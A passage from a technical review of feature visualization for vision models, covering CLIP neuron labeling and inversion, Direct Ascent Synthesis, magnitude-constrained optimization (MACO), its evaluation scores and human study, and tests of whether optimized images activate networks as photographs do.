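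They also propose that some features correspond to parts of speech, since CLIP has to match whole captions and not only nouns. The optimized image for one feature in layer 5 had sharp internal boundaries, and the two photographs that activated it most were a pair of airport pictures and a step-by-step iPod teardown. They suggest that it detects images that captions describe as "before and after" or "step-by-step". A second feature responded to views from above and a third to many copies of one object. The optimized image for the third showed a crowd of people, and it was clear only from the photographs that the feature responded more to repetition than to people.

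The photographs support some of these labels better than others. Those for "music" rule out a simple visual pattern, because a record player and a performer share little shape or texture, but "audio equipment and stages" would fit them almost as well. The skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons labeled "morbidity" would also fit "Halloween" or "horror film". Images that fit only one label, such as a funeral or a hospital ward, could help distinguish between the candidates. ImageNet is a poor source of such images because its classes are mostly animals and objects.

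The grammatical labels require the largest inference from the images. A feature that responds to collages with sharp borders would pick out the same two photographs without any connection to an adjective. Testing for that connection would require captions, or pictures of the written words as in the ResNet study. Ghiasi and colleagues also show seven of the ten top photographs for the morbidity and music features, and they chose which features to present, so the examples establish that such features exist but not how common they are.

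Later work on labelling neurons gives a reason to be strict about this. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine labels for neurons in vision models, compares its labels with those of two earlier methods, using a score (AUC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one neuron, the earlier methods proposed "python" and "turtle", and both labels scored 0.99, so a near-perfect score evidently doesn't rule out a different label.

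*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) avoids free-form labels chosen by researchers. For each feed-forward neuron in CLIP's image encoder, it ranks simple images of shapes by how strongly they activate the neuron, then calculates the share of the top images that have each known feature. The entropy of these shares measures the neuron's selectivity. It is zero if all the top images have the same single feature and rises as the features mix. The method works only for features that the dataset's designers included, and abstract concepts such as "morbidity" are hard to represent with shapes.

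### Inverting CLIP from a caption

Instead of a neuron, one can maximize the encoder's agreement with a sentence. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, look for

```
x* = arg max over x of [ cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β ‖x‖₁ ]
```

where V is the image encoder, T the text encoder, p the prompt and A a random augmentation. The two penalties are total variation and the sum of absolute pixel values. (The minus signs again correct a printed plus.)

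The run takes 3,400 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1. It starts from noise at 64 by 64 pixels and increases the resolution to 128 at step 900 and 224 at step 1,800, so the broad layout has to form before fine detail can appear. Each step averages over a batch of augmented copies, which are rotated by up to 30 degrees, shifted by up to 10 percent, rescaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2, and recoloured. On average, half of the copies also receive noise.

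Most of the published images come from a ViT-B/16 encoder. They show recognizable celebrities and combinations that are unlikely to be in any photograph, such as a panda as a mad scientist. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that shuffling the words of a caption barely changes its CLIP score. The image fits that finding, but an encoder that ignored who chases whom should still get it right by chance in about half of all runs, so a count over many runs would be better evidence than one image.

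In their study of gender, they made 100 images from different starting noise for the prompt "A successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified 98 of them as showing a man. For a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife, it classified all 100 images for each as showing a woman. The direction of the bias is clear enough, but the percentages exaggerate its size. Even if images of men match the prompt only slightly better than images of women, the optimizer can still produce a man nearly every time, because it always moves towards the better match.

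The same study contains a useful control, although Kazemi and colleagues use it to make a point about data curation. They inverted the names of nine celebrities, 100 times each, with one recipe and one architecture (ViT-B/16) but three sets of training data. They then ran the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which flags sexual content. These are the pooled percentages:

| Training data of the encoder | Flagged, five women (%) | Flagged, four men (%) |
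|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | 66 | 14 |
| LAION-2B | 17 | 11 |
| LAION-400M | 37 | 11 |

Since only the training data changed, the differences between the rows come from something in the encoders rather than from the recipe. A weakness is that the checker relies on CLIP embeddings, so patterns that fool one CLIP model might also fool the checker.

The images can also contain things the prompt did not mention. Inverting "A beautiful landscape" gave flagged images in three runs. The words closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the finished image's embedding included obscenities. The optimized image therefore lay in a different part of the embedding space from its target, even though the optimizer had been increasing their similarity. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat separate regions, which is called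 the modality gap. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) suggests that this gap is why inverting an image embedding gives more realistic pictures than inverting a caption.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get more natural-looking pictures from the same kind of objective by changing how they represent the image. They write it as a sum of components at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

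```
x = 1/2 + 1/2 · tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) )
```

P_r is a small image of r by r pixels, which the method enlarges to 224 by 224 before adding it to the others. The tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The method optimizes all the components at once, using 100 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2. Each step averages over 32 copies with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, and over three CLIP ViT-B/32 models.

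Like the Fourier parameterization, this is a form of preconditioning. A component with r pixels per side can represent at most r/2 waves across the image. All 205 components with r of at least 20 can therefore represent a broad pattern of 10 waves, but only 25 components can represent a fine pattern of 100 waves. Each pixel of a coarse component also affects many pixels of the full image and collects gradient from all of them. So broad patterns grow much faster than fine ones in a run of only 100 steps.

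In Fort and Whitaker's ablation, optimizing pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding augmentations and the three-model ensemble gave some structure, but a coherent scene appeared only after they added the multi-resolution sum. They report that the power spectrum of a finished image falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, as it does in photographs, and take this as a sign that the method produces natural images. However, the parameterization favours low frequencies by construction, so the spectrum reflects the optimization method more than it reflects CLIP.

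To obtain the pictures in their main gallery, Fort and Whitaker also added prompts unrelated to the subject. They gave "Optical Character Recognition" and "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3 each, and a phrase about rendering quality a weight of +0.3. Without the "Optical Character Recognition" prompt, CLIP tends to favour images that spell out the prompt in letters. Suppressing the lettering helps if the goal is a picture, but it hides the encoder's response to written text, which the typographic attacks exposed.

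Nothing in the recipe contains a picture of Cambridge or of a volcano, so the architecture and the ash plume in Fort and Whitaker's images have to come from gradients through CLIP. This supports their claim that an encoder trained only to match images with text holds much of the information needed to generate images. It doesn't mean that the encoder scores such images higher than noise. Fort and Whitaker argue that natural images and adversarial patterns both match the same embedding, and that the parameterization determines which kind the optimizer finds.

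The choice of encoder can also affect the results of a simpler recipe. The 2025 study of robust models started from a noisy grey image and maximized its similarity to a prompt. Ordinary CLIP models produced mainly noise, while models fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes produced clearly recognizable features of the subject. Adversarial training seems to remove many of the noise-like solutions that the multi-resolution sum avoids. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images. They couldn't identify the reason, and a recipe shared by all the models can't explain the difference by itself.

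### Comparing the two backbones

Inversion works on both ResNet and transformer backbones. Kazemi and colleagues show inverted images that blend concepts for several CLIP variants besides ViT-B/16, and Fort and Whitaker state that models other than ViTs work similarly well. Training data seems to matter more than architecture. Kazemi and colleagues compared three CLIP ResNet-50s and found that the one trained on 400 million image-caption pairs gave good images, while those trained on 12 million and 15 million gave poor ones. They attribute the difference to scale, though the datasets also differ in content.

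They also use scale to explain why CLIP inverts better than ImageNet classifiers. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) used a diffusion model to reconstruct 100 ImageNet photographs from the output of a CLIP ViT-B/32, and found CLIP much easier to invert than a classifier at the same depth. It suggests another explanation for the difference. CLIP may keep more of the original image because it has to serve many tasks, while a classifier can discard whatever doesn't help to separate its 1,000 classes.

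For single neurons the comparison is much weaker, because the ResNet and ViT studies differ in almost everything besides the backbone:

| | CLIP ResNet | CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Goh and colleagues | Ghiasi and colleagues |
| Units | Channels of the last convolutional layer | Feed-forward neurons, with examples from layers 5 and 10 |
| Objective | Regular and faceted | Sum over patches |
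| Evidence for the labels | Dataset examples, rendered words, hand-labelled images for some neurons | Top ImageNet photographs |
| Rate of readable units | 76% of a sample of 50 | Not measured |

Both found units that group images by meaning, which suggests that training on captions produces such units regardless of the backbone. The table doesn't show that either backbone gives more readable optimized images. A fair test would use the same optimization recipe on 50 random neurons from RN50x4 and 50 from a ViT that OpenAI trained on the same captions, then have people rate the images without knowing which model they came from.

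The transformer may not be the only obstacle to feature visualization. Goh and colleagues struggled to make it work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why. Throughout their paper, they describe the image side of CLIP as a ResNet. If the largest models were ResNets too, size caused trouble even without a transformer backbone. CLIP's ResNets do contain one attention layer, which pools the image at the end, but the neurons in the last convolutional layer come before it.

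### Newer work on CLIP and SigLIP

Newer studies of this family of encoders often use other kinds of visualization. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP trained with a sigmoid-based loss, is the image encoder in Google's Gemma 3. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the activations of features on image tokens opaque and uses attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of the encoder's last layers. The resulting heat map shows which regions of an 896 by 896 image feed each of the 256 visual tokens that reach the language model, but not which property of those regions mattered.

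*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reconstructs images from the full grid of SigLIP or SigLIP2 features. In one experiment, applying a fixed rotation to SigLIP2's features before reconstruction swapped red and blue in the image. The result was nearly identical to swapping the colours in the photograph first, then encoding and reconstructing it. This is good evidence that a simple direction-like structure in the feature space represents colour. The evidence comes from the whole feature vector, and a single coordinate might not have shown this structure.

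*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) also inverts CLIP, but to study the geometry of its embedding space and explicitly not to visualize units. The Rosetta-neuron study and the blind rating test also used top-activating images to judge CLIP units. Among these studies, the feed-forward images from 2022 are therefore still the main published set of optimized images for single neurons in CLIP transformers.

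## Fixing the frequency spectrum: magnitude-constrained optimization

Even for a well-chosen unit, the 2017 recipe often fails to produce a readable image on newer networks. In 2023, Fel and colleagues proposed magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), which restricts the images the optimizer can produce without changing the unit or the network. Every image must have the same amounts of coarse and fine detail as the average photograph, and the optimizer adjusts only where that detail appears.

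### Too much fine detail

Fel and colleagues used the 2017 Fourier method to make 10 images for each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet logits, then averaged the strength of each frequency across these images and, separately, across the ImageNet training photographs. The ViT's images had far more energy at high frequencies, which motivated the new method. Fel and colleagues write that older networks such as LeNet and VGG did not show this excess.

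The Fourier method can let too much fine detail build up because the weights w only slow its growth. Suppose w is 1 for a coarse wave and 0.01 for a fine one. Adam changes each coefficient by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Over the 2,560 steps of the 2017 run, at a rate of 0.05, a coefficient that the gradient always pushes in the same direction could reach about 128. The fine wave would then have a strength of 1.28 in the image, even if photographs contain almost none of it.

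Fel and colleagues suggest that the weights stop working once a model is too deep, but they don't test this by varying depth alone. A ViT also differs from VGG in its patches and attention, so the measurement establishes the excess but not its cause.

### Magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform assigns each wave in an image a complex number, z = a + ib. One can write the same number in polar form:

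```
z = r · exp(iφ)
```

The magnitude r gives the strength of the wave, and the phase φ gives the position of its crests. The 2017 method optimizes a and b, which changes r and φ at once.

A signal of four samples is enough to see what each part does. The inverse transform is

```
x[n] = (1/4) · Σ_k r_k · exp(iφ_k) · exp(2πi·k·n/4),   k, n = 0, 1, 2, 3
```

Set all four magnitudes to 4 and all phases to 0. At position 0 every term of the sum equals 4, so x[0] = 4. At position 1 the terms are 4, 4i, −4 and −4i, which cancel, and they cancel at positions 2 and 3 as well. The signal is a single spike at position 0. Now keep the magnitudes and change the phases to 0, −π/2, −π and −3π/2. The coefficients become 4, −4i, −4 and 4i. They cancel at position 0, and at position 1 every term equals 4, so the spike has moved one place to the right. Other phases change the shape as well as the position:

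| Magnitudes | Phases | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, −π/2, −π, −3π/2 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, π, 0 | 2, 2, −2, 2 |

In every row, the samples average 1 and their squares add up to 16, because the magnitudes alone determine both values. An image with fixed magnitudes therefore has a fixed total contrast, and the optimizer can only move that contrast around within the image.

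Fel and colleagues justify optimizing the phase by writing that people recognize objects by phase and not by magnitude, and they cite five works. The evidence seems less uniform, since one of the five, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorization in its title as "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude means magnitude). The argument is also about human vision, so it gives a reason to expect readable pictures but doesn't show whether a network relies on phase in the same way.

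### The optimization

MACO sets r to the average magnitude of each frequency over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and searches over φ only:

```
φ* = arg max over φ of  E_τ [ L( τ( F⁻¹( r · exp(iφ) ) ) ) ]
r  = average of |F(x)| over natural images x
```

L is the unit's activation, F the Fourier transform, and τ a random augmentation. The formula has no penalty term, so there is no λ to tune. One run goes as follows:

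1. Compute r once. The same r serves for every unit and every network.
2. Draw a random phase between −π and π for every frequency.
3. Combine r with the phases and apply the inverse transform to get an image of 512 by 512 pixels.
4. Add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, then cut out a random crop and resize it to the network's input size. The crop size comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 percent of the image and a standard deviation of 10 percent.
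5. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and update them with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0.
6. Return to step 3, for 256 steps in total.

The version of the 2017 method that Fel and colleagues compared against needed ten augmentations, and the original needed ten times as many steps.

For each wave, the gradient is an arrow in the complex plane. The part that points away from the origin would make the wave stronger, and the part at right angles to it would shift the wave sideways. MACO uses only the sideways part, so the gradient cannot change the amount of grain. At this learning rate, one NAdam step changes the phase by at most about one radian. That moves a wave that spans the image once by about 81 pixels, and a wave that repeats 100 times by less than one pixel. Broad shapes can therefore change quickly while fine texture adjusts in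 small shifts around them.

Optimizing only the phases also reduces the number of variables. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixel values per colour channel but only about half as many free phases, because the pixel values are real numbers.

Software versions of MACO use other settings. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, a documentation page for an open-source explainability library, lists a default of 256 steps, but with 32 crops averaged at each step and a noise level of 0.08. The average crop shrinks from 50 percent of the image at the start to 5 percent at the end. If the percentage refers to side length, the last crops are about 26 pixels wide, which is only enough to show a small patch of texture. Images from the library may not match the published ones, because crop size has a large effect on the results, as the ablation below shows. Serre Lab's *Horama* provides the PyTorch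 code for the paper.

### Transparency maps

Feature visualizations often contain repeated or irrelevant material that a reader may mistake for part of the feature. MACO's fixed contrast makes this more likely, because contrast that doesn't help activate the unit must still appear somewhere in the image.

Fel and colleagues therefore compute a transparency map, which makes the less important parts of the finished image see-through. Backpropagation has to pass through the pixels on its way to the phases, so the gradient for every pixel is available at no extra cost. MACO adds up its absolute value over the run:

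```
α = Σ_n | ∂L/∂x at step n |
```

Regions with high α stay opaque. The idea resembles SmoothGrad, a method that explains a classifier's decision on an image by averaging gradients over noisy copies of that image.

The published algorithm computes the map from the gradient with respect to the augmented image, where a pixel's coordinates depend on the crop. A map of the whole picture requires the gradient with respect to the image before cropping. Crops can also bias the map towards the middle. If every crop lies entirely inside the image, a central pixel falls into many more crops than a corner pixel and collects more gradient, regardless of what the unit responds to.

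A large gradient at a pixel also means only that changing the pixel would change the activation, not that the pixel already shows something the unit responds to. The sum weights the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, as heavily as the late ones.

Maps of this type are attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes MACO, reports that attribution maps were enough for finding biases in simple cases but of little use to real users in complex ones. One of the two explanations it considers is that the maps show which parts of an image matter but not what the model detects there. MACO generates a picture of what the model detects and uses the map only to mark which parts of that picture to trust.

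### Three scores for class images

Before 2023, researchers compared feature visualization methods mostly by eye. Fel and colleagues proposed three scores, which work only for class logits because computing them requires knowing what the picture should show.

The plausibility score measures how far a visualization is from real photographs of its class, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. It uses the distance to the nearest neighbour, a technique also used to detect unusual inputs. A lower score means the visualization is more plausible.

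The FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of visualizations with a set of photographs. Both sets go through Inception v3, an image classifier. One then takes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of its last-layer activations for each set and computes

```
FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2·(C₁C₂)^½ )
```

Identical distributions score 0, so lower is better here too. The photographs came from the ImageNet validation set. Fel and colleagues cropped the 512-pixel visualizations to their central 299 pixels.

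The transferability score is the share of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Computing it requires six additional pretrained networks. A pattern that works only because of quirks in one network should score badly.

The comparison used 500 images per method, each for a different ImageNet class, on a ResNetV2, a ViT and FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts many patch sizes. The pixel method in the table below optimizes pixels directly with the same ten augmentations as the Fourier method. The last two rows give the average of the six classifiers' separate results.

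| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Plausibility, pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID, MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| FID, pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability, MACO (%) | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| Transferability, Fourier (%) | 40 | 40 | 38 |

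MACO scores better in every comparison, but the margins vary widely. Lower is better for both plausibility score and FID. On the ViT, MACO's plausibility score is 40 percent lower than the Fourier method's, while its FID is only 6 percent lower. On the ResNetV2, its FID is less than 2 percent lower. All the FID values are high, so by this measure MACO's images are still very different from photographs.

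Fel and colleagues left out methods that use a generative model because, they argued, a learned image prior would inevitably improve the FID. A weaker form of this objection applies to MACO, since its magnitudes come from ImageNet and the scores improve with similarity to ImageNet. Some of MACO's gain in FID may therefore just reflect the magnitude constraint.

The transferability results are stronger evidence for MACO, because the other classifiers don't measure an image's spectrum. For images made from the ViT, MACO's scores ranged from 48 percent with MobileNet to 84 percent with ConvNeXt, compared with 37 and 55 percent for the Fourier method. However, all six classifiers are convolutional networks, which could explain why images made from the ResNetV2 transfer best despite having the worst FID, and why the ViT's images transfer least.

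The transferability score also favours images of features that networks share, so a faithful visualization can score low. If a network recognizes a class by a shortcut that no other network uses, a faithful visualization of that class's logit would show the shortcut, and other classifiers would not assign the image to the class.

### What the augmentations contribute

The ablation on FlexiViT removes the parts of MACO one after another, so each MACO row below lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

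| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without augmentations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing both augmentations more than doubles the logit, from about 5 to 11.7, but raises the FID from 208.1 to 324.5. The images activate the unit more strongly but are less natural, a trade-off that Fel and colleagues point out. The transparency map hardly affects the logit or the FID. It improves plausibility by 46 points, but they regard it as post-processing that leaves the visualization itself unchanged.

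The version without noise has the worst FID in the table, even though it has exactly the natural magnitudes that the diagnosis calls for. Its plausibility is slightly better than that of the Fourier method without augmentations. So an excess of high frequencies can't be the whole explanation for bad images. With the magnitudes fixed, gradient ascent can still find phases that activate the logit strongly but produce no recognizable image.

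The table doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the crops. Complete MACO uses crops and noise, the complete Fourier method uses ten other augmentations, and no row combines the Fourier method with MACO's crops. Crops may have some of the same effect as the constraint. If 25 percent refers to the side length, a typical crop is 128 pixels wide, and the network receives it enlarged to, say, 224 pixels. The crop can hold at most 64 waves across its width, while a 224-pixel image can hold 112. The enlarged crop therefore lacks most of the finest detail the network could otherwise see, and the noise can't restore that detail because MACO adds the noise before cropping. A Fourier run with the same crops and noise would show how much the fixed magnitudes add.

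The ablation's scores also differ from those in the main comparison. For FlexiViT, MACO's plausibility is 571.68 in one table and 1,473 in the other, and the Fourier method's is 673.3 and 1,815. The FID values differ too, though less. Fel and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which might come from a different set of layers or images. The two methods rank the same way in both tables, and the ratio between their plausibility scores is similar, so the conclusion still holds. But a new method's plausibility score can be compared with MACO's only if MACO is rerun under the same conditions.

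### A test with 174 people

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people understand a network, which scores that reward natural-looking images don't measure. They recruited 191 people through the online platform Prolific and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174.

In each trial, a participant saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that the network "favored", meaning the one that activated a particular class logit more. In one copy, the square covered the place where it lowered the activation most. In the other, it covered a different object or another part of the same object. In a pilot with 42 people, the second square was placed where it maximized the activation. This often put it on the background, and people who saw no visualizations still answered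 83 percent of trials correctly.

Three groups of participants saw the photographs next to a two-by-two grid of visualizations made with the Fourier method, MACO with the transparency map, or MACO without it, depending on the group. A fourth, control group saw no visualizations. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes (including peacock, cowboy boot and broccoli) on each of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT.

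The analysis estimates differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A difference of 0.69 doubles the odds, which would, for example, raise someone's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with map, against control | 0.69 | Yes |
| MACO without map, against control | 0.92 | Yes |
| MACO with map, against Fourier | 0.43 | Yes |
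| MACO without map, against Fourier | 0.66 | Yes |
| ResNet-50, against ViT | 0.49 | Yes |
| VGG16, against ViT | 0.35 | Yes |

The Fourier method did not do significantly better than showing nothing. The differences in the table imply that it was ahead of the control group by about 0.26, so it may have a small benefit that the study was too small to confirm. The two versions of MACO did not differ significantly, and the version without the map had the higher estimate, so the map has no demonstrated value to people, at least on this task.

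The ViT was the hardest network to predict. Fel and colleagues conclude that feature visualization struggles as networks grow but that MACO still helps with the deeper ones. The claim about MACO goes slightly beyond their analysis, because the reported estimates come from a regression that gives each method the same benefit on all three networks. They chose this model over a more complex one that let the benefit vary between networks, and the two fitted almost equally well. The ViT estimate also includes the control group, so part of the difficulty may lie in predicting a ViT at all, with or without visualizations.

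All the units were class logits, so a participant who recognized broccoli in the visualization could look for the copy in which the broccoli was still visible. This fairly tests whether the visualization shows the class, but people need feature visualization mostly for hidden units, which have no labels. The study also had no group that saw ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help more than a few real examples would.

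### Hidden units, inversion and concepts

For hidden units, Fel and colleagues show only MACO images, without scores or ratings. The images cover channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT and channels of a ViT.

They also use MACO for feature inversion, which starts from a photograph and searches for an image that produces similar activations in a chosen layer. Their example uses the second-to-last layer of a ViT. The resulting image should lack whatever the earlier layers discarded. But because MACO fixes the magnitudes, the inversion can't restore the photograph's own magnitude spectrum, even if the layer retains information about it.

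The ViT's class images contained what Fel and colleagues call phantom objects, which they take as a sign that the model ignores hue. They attribute this to the colour changes typical in training augmentations. They don't test the claim on photographs, although one could do so by shifting the hue of some test images and checking whether the logits change.

The most developed application combines MACO with CRAFT, a method that uses non-negative matrix factorization to split a layer's activations into a small number of directions, called concepts. MACO then makes an image for each concept. Lens, an interactive website, shows these images for the most important concepts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50, along with the photograph crops that best match each concept. Fel and colleagues show both because two different views of a concept make readers less likely to see only what they expect.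 The same approach works easily with directions from other methods, since the objective in Xplique accepts any vector in a layer's activation space.

### A natural spectrum and a natural image

Every MACO run starts with random phases and the average Fourier magnitudes of ImageNet images. This starting image already satisfies the constraint, but it looks like formless clouds. The constraint excludes images that are too grainy or too smooth overall, while the network's gradient and the augmentations have to shape the detail into a recognizable object, such as a shark.

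The spectra of individual photographs also differ from the average. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and a fence that fills the frame concentrates its energy at the few frequencies of its mesh. MACO spreads the energy as the average photograph does, so it can't draw an even mesh across the whole image. It also has to include more fine detail than a picture of mostly empty sky needs. One could test how much this matters for logits by replacing r with the average spectrum of photographs of the class. For hidden units, which have no class, one could use the photographs that activate them most.

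A more serious worry is that the constraint hides what the model uses. Suppose most training photographs of one class came from a camera with heavy sensor noise, and the classifier learned to treat grain as evidence for the class. An unconstrained optimizer might then fill the image with grain, an ugly result that correctly shows what the classifier learned. MACO keeps the grain at the ImageNet average, so it would probably show the object instead, and the researcher would miss the flaw. Fel and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that an informative visualization, especially of a spurious feature, may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, and that their scores would then penalize it.

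The counterargument is that photographs rarely contain nearly as much fine detail as the Fourier method produces on a ViT. A logit's response to the Fourier images may therefore have little to do with its behaviour on photographs, and a researcher who cares about that behaviour loses little by excluding them. Which argument is right probably depends on the unit. One can check by blurring photographs of a class slightly, so that only the highest frequencies disappear, and measuring how far the logit falls. If it barely moves, the grain in the Fourier images was most likely an artifact of the search, but if it falls a lot, MACO's cleaner picture leaves out something the model depends on. The 2023 evaluation doesn't include this check.

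Image quality under the constraint also varies between networks. Fel and colleagues report that the images in their own gallery become more abstract as the models become more complex. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still found highly repetitive patterns in MACO's images for a ResNet-50 and a ViT-L/32. The average spectrum rules out a perfectly regular repeat, for the same reason it rules out the even mesh, but a motif scattered at irregular intervals can match it.

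## Do optimized images activate a network as natural images do?

MACO gives an optimized image the frequency content of an average photograph, but the network may still process that image unlike any photograph. This matters when the image is used to predict how a unit responds to ordinary inputs. Researchers can compare the unit's activation on the optimized image with its natural activation range, the range of values it takes on photographs. They can also compare how optimized images and photographs activate the layers before the unit.

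### Activation ratio and percentile

Both of these measures need a reference set of photographs. For a unit with activation a(x) and an optimized image x*, they are

```
ratio      = a(x*) / (highest a(x) over the photographs)
percentile = 100 × (share of photographs with a(x) < a(x*))
```

In a hypothetical example, the reference set is the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. The 99.9th percentile of a unit's activations is 8, so 50 photographs score above 8, and the highest reaches 12. An optimized image reaches 40. Its ratio to the highest activation from a photograph is 40/12, or about 3.3, and its percentile is 100. The percentile would also be 100 at an activation of 13 or 400, so it doesn't measure how far an image's activation exceeds those of the photographs. It is more useful for weaker images. An optimized image that reached only 8 would be at the 99.9th percentile,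 meaning that one photograph in a thousand activates the unit more strongly.

A ratio of 3.3 means that the unit's activation is outside its natural range. The layers after it have probably never received a value near 40, so their response may not resemble their response to any photograph.

The ratio doesn't show that the image displays the wrong feature, because many objectives average a channel over all positions in the image. Suppose the unit detects fur, and its strongest photograph has a value of 40 at the 30 percent of positions that contain fur and 0 elsewhere. The average is 12. An image covered entirely in the same fur would reach 40, although no single position would be unusual. Comparing values at single positions can therefore help to separate a harmless excess from a strange one. If no photograph exceeded 15 at any position, covering the whole image could raise the average to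 15 at most, and the rest would have to come from something the photographs don't contain.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies. A unit's activation cannot fall below zero after a ReLU, but the zero point of a logit is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. If one subtracted 10 from every activation of the invented unit, the photographs would peak at 2, the optimized image would score 30, and the ratio would rise to 15, while the percentile would stay the same. The reference set matters too. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would probably include one that scores above 12, which would bring the ratio below 3.3.

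*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) compared optimized images with photographs on 45 channels of GoogLeNet. The optimized images used the 2017 recipe, and the photographs came from the 200 in the ImageNet validation set that activated each channel most. The optimized images almost always activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. This may be partly because the objective was a channel's average activation over the whole image. Repeating one motif everywhere raises that average, and few photographs do this.

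Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimizer early, when each image's activation roughly matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had much less colour contrast than full visualizations, looked no more like photographs and hardly showed any meaningful feature. This isn't surprising, because a run that starts from noise and ends at an activation of 40 has to pass through 12, when the image is only half formed. Many images give the unit an activation of 12, and most of them are not photographs.

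The size of the gap varies between networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that optimized images and photographs activated a ResNet-50 over more similar ranges if the network had been adversarially trained. For some units of that network, a photograph even produced a slightly higher activation than the optimized image. In those cases the optimizer missed the maximum, so a low ratio of optimized to natural activation doesn't guarantee a good optimized image.

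### A sanity check on the path

An optimized image can activate a unit as strongly as natural images do while activating the earlier layers differently. The ratio and percentile can't detect this, so Geirhos and colleagues examined the layers before the unit. Their 2023 test used GoogLeNet and images that the 2017 recipe produced for its logits. They chose logits because the class label shows what each one should respond to. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should also activate the intermediate units, such as paw detectors, that cat photographs activate.

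For two images and one layer, they listed all the layer's activations on each image and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the lists. This replaces every activation by its rank in its own list and then correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if both images put the layer's values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged this correlation over three kinds of pairs:

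- two photographs of the same class (s_same)
- two photographs of different classes (s_diff)
- a photograph and an optimized image of the same class (s_opt)

The raw numbers are hard to compare between layers, so they rescaled them:

```
path similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)
```

An optimized image scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if the correlations were 0.50 for the same class, 0.30 for different classes and 0.32 for the optimized images, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

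In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the score was roughly 0. The activations from a picture optimized for "cat" resembled those from cat photographs about as much as the activations from pictures of pizza or aeroplanes did. The score rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may have different low-level features from a photograph, but expected a match in the middle and upper layers, where Olah and colleagues had found detectors for object parts and more complex concepts.

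Geirhos and colleagues tested only a small sample, because they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs across GoogLeNet's 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 values, would take about 1,800 years. They drew 10 classes at random, made 10 optimized images for each, left out images that the network misclassified and compared only a fraction of the remaining pairs. The result is strong for one optimization method on one network's logits, but they say that other networks might give different results.

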